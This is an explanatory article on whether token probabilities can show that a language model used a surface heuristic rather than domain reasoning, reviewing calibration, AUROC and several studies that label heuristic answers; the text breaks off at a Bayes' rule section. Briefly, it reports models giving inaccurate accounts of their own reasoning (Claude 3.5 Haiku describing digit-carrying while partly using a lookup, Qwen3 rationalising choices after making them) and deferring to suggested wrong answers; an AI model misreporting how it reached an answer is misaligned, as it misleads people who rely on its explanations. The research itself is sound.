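# Can token probability show when a language model relies on heuristics rather than domain reasoning?

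## What are token probabilities, and what would they have to detect?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then selects one. Anyone who runs an open model can read these token probabilities, and some companies' services return them along with the text. Researchers mostly use them to estimate whether an answer is right. It would be harder to use them to infer whether the model reached the answer from the facts and rules of the subject or from a surface cue, such as a famous name.

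*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies comparisons such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" A model could answer by recalling that the Danube runs for about 2,850 km and the Rhine for about 1,230 km and comparing the two numbers, or it could pick the more famous river. If the Danube is the more famous name in the model's training text, both methods give the same answer, and a reader who sees only "the Danube" cannot tell which one the model used. The reader might hope that the probability of the word "Danube" differs between the two methods.

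### From scores to probabilities

The last step of the model's computation produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a score can be any real number. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. A token probability therefore measures how high a token's score is relative to the others, but not why. A remembered length and a famous name could produce the same probability.

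Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the three tokens above, the entropy is about 0.83 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three tokens, and a token with probability 1 would give zero. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits instead, as *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) does for machine translation. The same distribution then has an entropy of 1.20 bits.

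Software usually returns the logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to rate journal articles from one to four stars. In one reply, the token "3" had a log-probability of −0.0032. Exponentiating this gives a probability of 0.997. The second most likely token, "2", had a log-probability of −5.75, or a probability of about 0.003. The service listed only the five most likely tokens at each position, so users can estimate the entropy but not compute it exactly.

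Most answers have more than one token. If a model writes "the Danube river" with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for the three words, the probability of the whole phrase is their product, 0.36. Products shrink as text gets longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. This is the same as averaging the three log-probabilities and exponentiating the result. The 0.5 on "river" reflects a choice of wording rather than anything about geography, since the model could have stopped after "Danube".

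All of these numbers also depend on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, for five open models on four question-answering datasets. The geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. The preceding text also includes any chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, point out that the words before a "yes" may fully justify its very high probability, and that it is not obvious how to account for the probabilities of those earlier words.

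### What studies mean by "confidence"

Many studies use the word "confidence" for several distinct quantities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods of estimating confidence. Ten use token probabilities, 13 use the consistency of responses to the same input, and four use what the model writes about itself.

Answer probability is the probability of the token or tokens that state the final answer, such as "Danube". An average over the whole response also includes every other word. In Thelwall and Yang's example, the reply opened with "Score", which had a probability of only 0.77 because the model might have begun with a formatting mark instead. The token that carried the rating had a probability of 0.997, but the geometric mean over the reply's five tokens works out at 0.95. Entropy describes all the candidate tokens at one position, not just the one the model chose.

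Agreement between repeated samples can be measured without token probabilities. A researcher asks the same question ten times, and if seven replies name the Danube, the agreement is 0.7. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refinement called semantic entropy, which first groups the replies by meaning, so that "the Danube" and "it's the Danube" count together. It then adds up the probability in each group and takes the entropy over the groups. Two groups with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 have an entropy of 0.61 nats.

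Stated confidence is the level of confidence a model writes when asked. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten options, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

These quantities can differ widely for the same answers. Pawitan and Holmes gave GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, 250 arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The median probability of its answer word was above 0.995 and its stated confidence was 100 out of 100 every time, but it was right on only 66% of the arguments. When asked in separate sessions to think again carefully, it changed 88% of its answers. Across several models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average confidence computed from token probabilities. Thelwall and Yang also asked ChatGPT for percentages,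 and its most common reply gave three stars a 40% chance. In repeated runs on those same articles, it awarded three stars more than 90% of the time. The token probabilities matched its behaviour much more closely.

The term "token probability" also doesn't always mean the probability of the answer itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for the probabilities of the digits in which the model states its confidence, averaged into one score. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes a method that asks the model whether an answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True".

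### Heuristics, shortcuts and domain reasoning

A heuristic is a simple rule, based on a surface cue, that often gives the right answer without using the relevant facts or principles. The term's modern use comes largely from psychology, where it isn't necessarily a criticism. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) describe heuristics as processes that "ignore part of the information", and they treat how well a given heuristic works as an empirical question.

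The closest human parallel to the river question is the recognition heuristic, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) set out in *Models of Ecological Rationality*. When a person recognises only one of two objects, the rule is to infer that the recognised object has the higher value. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans got it right, and so did all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. The sample is tiny, but the mechanism is clear enough. People hear more about big cities, so not recognising a city's name is evidence that the city is smaller. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure the strength of the cue by its recognition validity, R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong inferences the rule would make. A rule that is right on 80 pairs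 and wrong on 20 has a validity of 0.8. Choosing the more famous river only loosely resembles this rule, since a language model will have seen both names many times.

A shortcut is a heuristic whose cue has only an incidental link to the right answer, so it fails when that link breaks. Plausibility can serve as a shortcut for grammar. In ordinary text, the plausible reading of a sentence is nearly always the grammatical one, so a model can rely on plausibility alone until it meets a sentence that describes something odd. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on plausible and implausible sentences. At the third level of complexity, without extended reasoning, accuracy on easy questions was 84.1% for plausible sentences and 66.9% for implausible ones. The gap was not universal, and on some harder questions accuracy was higher for implausible sentences. Researchers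 use the term "shortcut" loosely, and Lehmann and colleagues also apply it to fame.

Domain reasoning means reaching an answer through the facts, rules or calculations that make it correct. For the rivers, the model would recall both lengths and compare them. In one borderline case, a model might recall the memorised sentence "the Danube is longer than the Rhine", which uses a relevant fact but involves no comparison.

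A model can also use both routes for one answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal features that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, used to add 36 and 59. Some features worked like a lookup table, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others did the calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup. Labeling such an answer "heuristic" or "reasoned" is a simplification, so any test of whether probability can recover the label has the same limitation.

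### Calibration and ranking

Two standard measures describe how well a probability predicts that an answer is right. Calibration is agreement between probability and accuracy: of the answers to which a model gives 80%, 80% should be correct. To put a number on departures from this, researchers sort answers into bins by probability and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

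In this formula, nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, aₖ is the accuracy in the bin and cₖ is the average probability in the bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers a probability of 0.9 and gets 45 (75%) right, and gives another 40 a probability of 0.6 and gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and weighting them by 60/100 and 40/100 gives an ECE of 0.11.

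AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value means that negative cases tend to rank above positive ones. Suppose two right answers have probabilities 0.95 and 0.75, and two wrong ones have 0.85 and 0.55. The right answer has the higher probability in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four probabilities would change their calibration but not the AUROC.

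GPT-4-turbo gave a confidence of 100 for every answer on the 250 arguments, but only 66% of its answers were correct. Its ECE is therefore 0.34, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because a constant score cannot rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

Good calibration is no evidence of domain reasoning. Suppose the more famous river is the longer one in 80% of pairs. A model that always picks the more famous river with a probability of 0.8 is then perfectly calibrated, even though it never uses the rivers' lengths.

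### Detecting errors and detecting heuristics

An answer can come from domain reasoning or from a heuristic, and it can be right or wrong. For each of these four cases, the table gives an example, an invented answer probability, and what an error detector and a heuristic detector should each do with the answer.

| Case | Example | Answer probability | Error detector | Heuristic detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
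| Reasoned and right | Recalls both lengths, compares them, answers "Danube" | 0.75 | Pass | Pass |
| Reasoned and wrong | Recalls a false length for the Danube, compares correctly, answers "Rhine" | 0.55 | Flag | Pass |
| Heuristic and right | Picks the more famous river, which is also the longer | 0.95 | Pass | Flag |
| Heuristic and wrong | Picks the more famous river, which is the shorter | 0.85 | Flag | Flag |

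The detectors should agree on the top and bottom rows and disagree on the middle two. Cases like those in the middle rows occur in practice. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two medical answers, one from a smaller and one from a larger model of the same family. Both are fluent, confident and similar in form, but they differ on one anatomical fact. The wrong answer follows from a false premise through an orderly argument, which the paper describes as the typical form of error among the models it tested.

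Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common too, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) used other language models to grade the written steps of three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers fell below the threshold for sound reasoning. In Advani's illustration, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and still arrives at 12. This is evidence that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, but the percentages don't measure how often models use heuristics. Advani sorted a sample of the flawed steps by hand, and about 60% of those from ordinary prompting were calculation errors, which are often failed attempts at domain reasoning.

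*Position* (2025), a paper on testing models trained only to predict text, describes a model that was given two premises: that Sam made dinner if Ann had lunch, and that Sam made dinner. The model concluded that Ann had lunch, which does not follow. It used the same internal circuits that had produced valid conclusions from other premises. If the same process can produce both valid and invalid conclusions, then whether a conclusion is correct does not show which process produced it.

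With the table's invented probabilities, treating low probability as a sign of error gives an AUROC of 0.75, as computed above. The same four probabilities give an AUROC of zero when low probability is treated as a sign of a heuristic instead, because both heuristic answers have higher probabilities than both reasoned ones.

A detector that flags every wrong answer and no right one can still be nearly useless for finding heuristics. Its AUROC as a heuristic detector is 0.5 plus half the difference between the error rate of heuristic answers and the error rate of reasoned answers. If heuristic answers are wrong 25% of the time and reasoned ones 10%, the AUROC is 0.575. It reaches 1 only if every heuristic answer is wrong and every reasoned answer is right. Where the heuristic is more accurate than reasoning, the AUROC falls below 0.5. In the San Diego question, for example, if the Germans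 are counted as heuristic users and the Americans as reasoners, a perfect error detector would pick out the heuristic users with an AUROC of about 0.33.

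## How can researchers establish that a model used a heuristic?

To calculate an AUROC for a heuristic detector, researchers need a set of answers that they already know to be heuristic or reasoned. An error detector needs only answers known to be right or wrong, which are easier to get. If a model is asked whether the Danube or the Rhine is longer, researchers can check its answer by looking up the lengths. To determine how the model arrived at "Danube", they have to rely on indirect evidence. That evidence can't include the answer's probability, because probability is the signal they want to test.

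Wrong labels distort the test. Suppose a study has equal numbers of heuristic and reasoned answers and mislabels a random fraction e of each. A detector with a true AUROC of A will have a measured AUROC of 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5). If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores only 0.8, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 scores 0.65. Systematic labelling mistakes are worse than random ones. If a study tends to label answers to hard questions as heuristic, and the model gives those answers lower probabilities, then probability will seem to detect heuristics even if it only detects difficulty.

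A model's own account of what it did is the simplest label, but an unreliable one. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits when it had partly used something like a lookup table. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning that Qwen3 models wrote before comparing two entities. In many cases, the model seemed to choose first and then produce numbers that supported the choice. The amount of reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a model used a heuristic either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models in four families. The reasoning model wasn't less prone to cognitive biases in any family, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer.

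Most studies therefore infer a model's method from its behaviour. They compare the model's choices with its knowledge, or change the question and see whether the answer changes.

### Comparing choices with the model's own numbers

Lehmann and colleagues studied comparisons because researchers can easily ask a model for the relevant knowledge separately. They took ten numerical attributes from the public database Wikidata: atomic number, building height, mountain elevation, river length, stadium capacity, university enrolment, city population, country population, chilli pepper heat, and people's social media follower counts. Most attributes covered about 1,000 entities. They paired each entity with one partner from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half, to get a mix of close and easy comparisons.

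The researchers tested each model on every pair with twelve prompts. They asked for the larger entity in three wordings and the smaller in three others, and used each wording with the names in both orders. The ten models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families and ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model for the numbers themselves, such as the length of the Danube in kilometres.

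The models' choices often contradicted their own numbers. Ranking the two entities by those numbers would have been consistently and substantially more accurate than the models' choices. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Larger models chose more accurately, but better knowledge doesn't always explain why, since the numbers from Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate rankings than those from some much bigger models. The method slightly overstates the numbers' accuracy because, when a reply contained several valid numbers, the software kept the one closest to the truth.

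A choice that contradicts the model's numbers suggests that the model didn't compare them, but it doesn't show what the model did instead. The model might have guessed or recalled a different length while comparing. Researchers have to measure a cue to show that the model used it.

### Separating the cues from the truth

Lehmann and colleagues measured three cues: popularity, estimated from page views; the order of the names in the prompt; and co-occurrence, or how strongly a name is associated with words like "longest" rather than "shortest". They estimated co-occurrence from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the contexts they appear in.

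Heuristic cues often point to the correct answer. The more popular entity was the larger one in 61% of river pairs and 68% of country pairs, so a model that always picked the more popular name would look moderately knowledgeable. (Chemical elements were an exception, at 24%, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are better known.) To separate the cues from the correct answer, the researchers sorted the comparisons by whether popularity, order, co-occurrence and the model's own numbers each pointed to it. This gives 16 combinations, and they sampled the same number of comparisons from each. In the resulting subset, every cue is right exactly half the time and independent of the others. For Qwen3-32B, this discarded most of the data, keeping 3,872 of 18,322 river comparisons and 90 of 4,704 country comparisons.

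They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

RR = P(correct | cue points to the truth) / P(correct | cue points away from it)

If a model is right 66% of the time when the larger river is more famous and 55% when it is less famous, the risk ratio for popularity is 1.2. A cue with no effect has a ratio of 1.

Order was the strongest cue in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, meaning the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model preferred. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. The ratio for the model's own numbers increased with model size, reaching about 1.5 in the largest models. We can use these ratios to compare cues within one model but not to compare models, because the same gain in accuracy produces a larger ratio when the starting accuracy is lower.

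Balancing only protects against the cues that the researchers measured. They therefore computed the E-value, RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), where RR is the observed risk ratio. This is the minimum association, expressed as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured factor would need with both the cue and correct answers to explain the whole effect. The E-value for order in Qwen3-1.7B was 3.28, so only a very strong factor could explain that effect. For popularity and co-occurrence, it was only about 1.1 to 1.6, so a fairly weak factor could explain those effects.

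Hidden cues can be far stronger than that. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) examines a benchmark in which specialised chemistry models must pick the molecule that produced a given mass spectrum. The benchmark's creators had taken the correct molecules and the decoys from different sources, and the two groups wrote their chemical formulas in slightly different formats. A classifier that exploited the formatting scored above 99%. Balancing the molecules by fame would not have revealed this cue.

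### Labelling individual choices

Risk ratios summarize many answers, but testing a heuristic detector requires a label for each answer. To produce these labels, Lehmann and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from weighted inputs, to predict which of two names the language model would choose. Its inputs were which entity was more popular and which was more strongly associated with words for large values. The regression could also learn a general preference for the first or second name, but it had no access to lengths, heights or populations.

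Averaged over the ten attributes, these predictions were right for 59% to 70% of choices, depending on the language model. For the smallest models, the regression predicted choices better than the models' own numbers did. For larger models, the numbers became the better predictor, though the regression remained competitive. Combining the two predictions gives four labels:

| Does the choice match the model's numbers? | Does it match the prediction from cues? | Label |
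|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Numerical reasoning |
| No | Yes | Surface cues |
| Yes | Yes | Ambiguous |
| No | No | Unexplained |

These labels can't distinguish a real strategy from a guess, because there are only two names to choose from. Whenever the numbers and the cues point to different names, any choice will match one of them. A model that guessed at random would get "numerical reasoning" and "surface cues" labels equally often, and would make as many unexplained choices as ambiguous ones. The unexplained share is therefore a rough check on guessing. It was low for the larger models, which makes their labels more credible, but notably high for the smallest model.

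A more serious problem in testing token probability is that the clear labels nearly coincide with correctness. Choices labelled "numerical reasoning" were mostly right and those labelled "surface cues" mostly wrong, because a choice gets the second label only if it goes against the model's numbers, which are usually correct. On these two groups, a measure that detects errors well would also appear to detect heuristics well. Cases in which a cue led to the right answer could distinguish error detection from heuristic detection, but most of them are in the ambiguous group.

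The researchers classified some of the ambiguous choices by asking the questions again with the names swapped, which reverses the order cue but doesn't change the other two cues. In almost every model, they reclassified about 30% of these choices as "numerical reasoning", because the model kept its answer even though the regression now predicted the other name. Smaller and mid-sized models often switched to the other name, as the regression predicted. In the larger models, about half of the choices stayed ambiguous.

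The labels also show when models use their numbers. Lehmann and colleagues first compared the gap between the two numbers the model had given, on a logarithmic scale, across the two clearly labelled groups. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In 1B models, the gap was about the same in both groups (d ≈ 0.04). In 32B models, it was much larger for choices that followed the numbers (d ≈ 0.79). Larger models tended to use their numbers when the two were far apart and even a rough memory was good enough. They tended to follow cues when their numbers were inaccurate or unstable.

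The study measured a model's confidence by how much the extracted number varied across three wordings of the same question. A model that gives a river's length as 500, 1,000 and 1,500 km has a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.4. The researchers used token probabilities only to select which of the three numbers to keep, and they didn't measure the probability of the model's final answer. The apparent link between heuristic use and low confidence therefore may not hold for answer probability. When asked which of two rivers is longer, a model could be very unsure of both lengths and still give "Danube" a probability of 0.99 because the name is famous. The study doesn't show how often that happens.

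### Disguising familiar problems

Researchers can also get a label by changing a feature of the problem that shouldn't affect the answer. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie et al., 2024) defines token bias as a predictable shift in a model's output when the wording of a problem changes but its logic doesn't. One of its tests uses the Linda problem from psychology. After reading that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers gave models a solved example of this problem followed by a new problem of the same type. When they changed the name in the example from Linda to Bob, every model they tested did worse.

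To judge whether such a drop could be chance, Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test on matched pairs. It ignores the pairs in which the model gets both versions right or both wrong and compares the other two counts:

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

n₁₂ is the number of pairs in which the model solves only the original, and n₂₁ is the number in which it solves only the altered version. With counts of 60 and 30, z is −3.16, well beyond the conventional threshold of ±1.96. The models date from 2024 and earlier, but the method still applies. The result describes a whole set of answers, but any one of the 60 pairs could have differed by chance. Labelling a single question requires repeated sampling. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), for example, samples ten answers with a planted cue and ten without.

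*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight more recent models, each with and without chain of thought, on 50 textbook probability exercises and 20 probability problems that tend to trigger a wrong intuition. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. The two sets contain different problems, and the second may simply be harder, so the gap is not a clean measure of heuristic use.

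A separate test by Avena and colleagues comes closer to establishing that a model used a heuristic. They rewrote classic paradoxes as different stories with the same mathematical structure. Models solved nearly all of the classic versions, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the rewritten ones. This drop probably understates the effect of familiarity, since some of the stronger models still identified the original paradox.

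One test problem resembles the Monty Hall problem but has the opposite answer. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another that hides a goat, and the contestant does better by switching. In the new version, two sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants the sheep that is valuable. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door and reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host had only the ordinary one to show. If it hides the car, the host could have shown either sheep and would have shown the ordinary one half the time. Having the valuable sheep is therefore twice as likely as having the car, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch". This is better evidence of a heuristic than an ordinary error would be, because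 recalling the original problem would produce the same wrong answer.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine recent models, without extended reasoning, answered 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered versions correctly. People did the reverse, getting 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right.

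Fascendini and colleagues coded the strategy of each reply separately from its correctness, and found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles involved looking for a trick that wasn't there. They also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the more often it failed the altered version. If a model gives the original riddle's answer to both versions, recall is the likely source of both the right answer and the wrong one. This evidence can therefore help identify heuristic answers that happen to be right, which Lehmann and colleagues' labels mostly leave out. However, the strategy labels depend on the model's one-sentence explanation, which may not describe how it reached its answer.

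Researchers can run a finer test when the cue varies by degree. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Six of the seven models preferred walking. The study then varied the distance and recorded the difference between the log-probabilities of "walk" and "drive", both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where distance is a sensible reason to choose. The two curves had much the same shape in all seven models, which suggests that the answer depended on distance in both cases. The evidence comes from how the token probabilities changed with distance, which a single probability for "walk" at 100 metres would not have shown. Cipher experiments likewise keep a rule fixed and vary how plausible the decoded answer is.

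All these tests assume that the change affects only the cue. Replacing horses with bunnies in a logic puzzle probably satisfies that assumption, but Jiang and colleagues also changed the numbers in some of their tests, which can make the puzzle easier or harder. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites with the same meaning sometimes changed a model's internal comparisons more than edits that changed the meaning. So when a model answers a disguised problem differently, the cause may be the missing cue or the unfamiliar text.

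### Adding distractors

Researchers can also add an irrelevant sentence to an otherwise unchanged problem. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues did this with arithmetic word problems in *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024). If the question is how many apples Judy has, a sentence about Judy's mother shares a name with the question but may be useless for answering it. A model that picks facts by matching words will use that sentence anyway.

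Any extra sentence might confuse a model, so Aoki and colleagues compared word-matching distractors with random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, PaLM 2 used the random distractor in 18.4% of problems and the word-matching one in 57.9%. For GPT-4, the figures were 21.1% and 35.5%. The difference between the two rates is the evidence for the heuristic. On artificial problems, however, GPT-3.5 used the word-matching distractor less often than the random one, and GPT-4 almost never used either.

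Their second experiment gave models five-step problems with the correct steps supplied up to some point, then checked whether the model chose the right next fact or a distractor. Models chose distractors more often when many steps remained, most clearly PaLM 2 and GPT-4. A model can therefore start with a heuristic and finish with a proper calculation, so a single label per answer can be too coarse. By the time the model writes the final answer, that answer's probability may mostly reflect the calculation.

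Distractors affect newer models too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant details added. The model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, were far higher on the distracting words when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the attention caused the errors.

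A distractor can also be a suggested wrong answer, which Avena and colleagues added to their probability problems. Accuracy fell by 11% in relative terms when they gave only the wrong answer, by 7% when they added a faulty justification they wrote themselves, and by 34% when the justification came from another model's mistaken reply. A model that adopts a bare answer is probably deferring to the user, but one that adopts an answer with a plausible justification may have followed the argument and missed the flaw, which is closer to failed domain reasoning than to using a heuristic.

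Answers can also switch for reasons unrelated to the suggestion. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 30.0% when the prompt attributed a wrong answer to an expert and 49.9% when it contained neutral filler. This comparison doesn't rule out that models favour an option they have just read, whoever recommends it, or that some models would have switched answers anyway.

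### Hiding the subject matter

In specialised fields, researchers can remove the information that lets a model use domain knowledge or memorised answers. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) did this for chemistry in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*. They built on *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (2026). By their account, that paper found that models predict molecular weight almost perfectly until a simple mathematical transformation changes the target values. This suggests that the models use a shortcut such as counting tokens.

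Busch and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 molecules with a measured property and asked them to predict that property for other molecules. The prompt described each molecule as a SMILES string, a text notation in which benzene is "c1ccccc1". The researchers used six levels of blinding. The first named the property and gave the original values. Later levels called it only a "molecular property", then called it a "sample property" and replaced every chemical symbol with an arbitrary character. At every second level, the researchers also reversed the values and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100.

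The effect of blinding depended on the property. For lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water), the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the measurements fell from 0.72 without blinding to 0.35 with full blinding. For solubility in water, it fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. Verbatim recall doesn't seem to explain the difference. Without examples to learn from, the models matched the first three digits of the true value for 0.33% of molecules in both datasets, compared with about 96% for atomic weights, which they had clearly memorised.

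Strong models can easily undo partial blinding. The researchers checked this with boiling points that the models had memorized. Among predictions with the correct first digit, 87% also had the correct second digit, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Hiding the name of the property lowered this only to 83%. Rescaling the values while still naming the property lowered it to 52%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 74%, apparently because it recalled each boiling point and worked out the conversion from the examples. Only the blinding levels with scrambled strings brought the figure close to chance.

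A model can perform well after blinding without reasoning about chemistry. In the baselines Busch and colleagues report, a simple regression on how often each character appears in the string reached a correlation of 0.89 for solubility and 0.40 for lipophilicity, about as good as the fully blinded language models. A model that can't tell which symbol stands for carbon can't reason about chemistry, so its remaining performance comes from general pattern-fitting. Some of the performance lost to blinding may have come from genuine chemical knowledge. This makes it hard to accept the paper's suggestion that performance which survives blinding indicates robust reasoning and performance which collapses indicates contamination or shallow heuristics. The paper also describes the drop for lipophilicity as a sign of reliance on prior knowledge, which fits the evidence better.

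Prior knowledge doesn't always help. On a third property, the energy needed to split a molecule into separate atoms, full blinding raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation from about 0.06 to 0.44. The model had apparently been relying on wrong assumptions about the property or the scale of its values. Blinding can therefore lower performance by removing useful chemical knowledge or raise it by removing a bad assumption, so researchers need further evidence before attributing either change to a shortcut.

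Blinding can also make the task harder. As a check on their rescaling, the researchers passed the solubility values through a sine wave, so that very different solubilities could share the same target value. The correlations of three leading models fell by about 17 to 23 points in most cases. But the correlation of a standard method that predicts from the most similar molecules also fell, from 0.81 to 0.49, even though that method doesn't rely on memorised values.

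## Why might probability reveal how an answer was reached?

Once researchers have labelled answers as heuristic or reasoned, they can check whether the model assigns different probabilities to the two groups. The difference could plausibly go in either direction. A model might use heuristics mainly when it has little else to go on, which would make heuristic answers less probable. But a strong cue might favour one answer well above the alternatives, which would make heuristic answers more probable.

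### Two opposed hypotheses

The weak-knowledge hypothesis has three premises:

1. When a model knows the relevant facts well, they give one answer a much higher score than the others.
2. When its knowledge is weak, the scores stay close together and a surface cue settles the choice.
3. The cue gives only a slight push, so the winning answer stays barely ahead.

If all three premises are true, heuristic answers will tend to have low probability. Lehmann and colleagues provide some evidence for the second premise. They found that models relied more on cues where their numerical knowledge was noisy, and this pattern was clearest in the larger models.

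*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism that could link token probability to reliance on a heuristic. In the last layer of models with up to 7 billion parameters, it found neurons (individual units of the network) that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. When Pythia 410M, a small open model, was less certain of the next token, as measured by higher entropy, its predictions were closer to plain word frequencies. An uncertain model would therefore lean towards common words without strongly favouring any of them. However, word frequency is a much cruder cue than a river's fame, and the experiment used ordinary text rather than questions.

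The strong-association hypothesis has four premises:

1. Some cues and answers occur together very often in training text.
2. Training raises the score of an answer that often follows a cue, whether or not the facts support the link.
3. A strong enough link can put an answer's score so far ahead that its probability comes close to 1.
4. Domain reasoning often leaves some doubt between candidates, so reasoned answers have lower probabilities.

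In *Certain but not Probable*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) found an extreme example of the third premise. They asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to flip a coin, five times with the word "fair" in the prompt and five times without it. Both models answered "heads" every time, with an average probability of at least 0.998. The DeepSeek model also chose the seven of hearts every time it was told to pick a card at random, with an average probability of 0.994, although each card has a probability of only 0.019 in a random draw. Weak knowledge can't easily explain this, because both models could describe the correct odds when asked.

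Not every prompt had this effect. GPT-4.1's answers for a spin of a roulette wheel had an average probability of only 0.13. These prompts also have no correct answer, so they don't show how heuristic answers compare with reasoned ones.

The two hypotheses could hold for different questions. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the gap between their scores is a contribution from knowledge plus one from a cue. The probability of the chosen answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). The numbers below are invented, and a real network is unlikely to separate the two contributions this neatly.

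| Situation | Knowledge | Cue | Gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned, no cue | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Weak cue, no knowledge | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Strong cue, no knowledge | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Strong cue, knowledge favours the other answer | −2 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |

The weak cue gives a lower probability than reasoning, and the strong cue alone gives a higher one, 0.98. When the strong cue overrides contrary knowledge, the probability falls to exactly that of the reasoned answer. If the model's knowledge is usually right, a lower probability among strong-cue answers would therefore be a sign of error, even though all of those answers are heuristic.

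### Why the direction matters

Bayes' rule shows how much a low probability should change someone's estimate that an answer is heuristic. If H stands for a heuristic answer, R for a reasoned one and "low" for a probability below some chosen cutoff, then:

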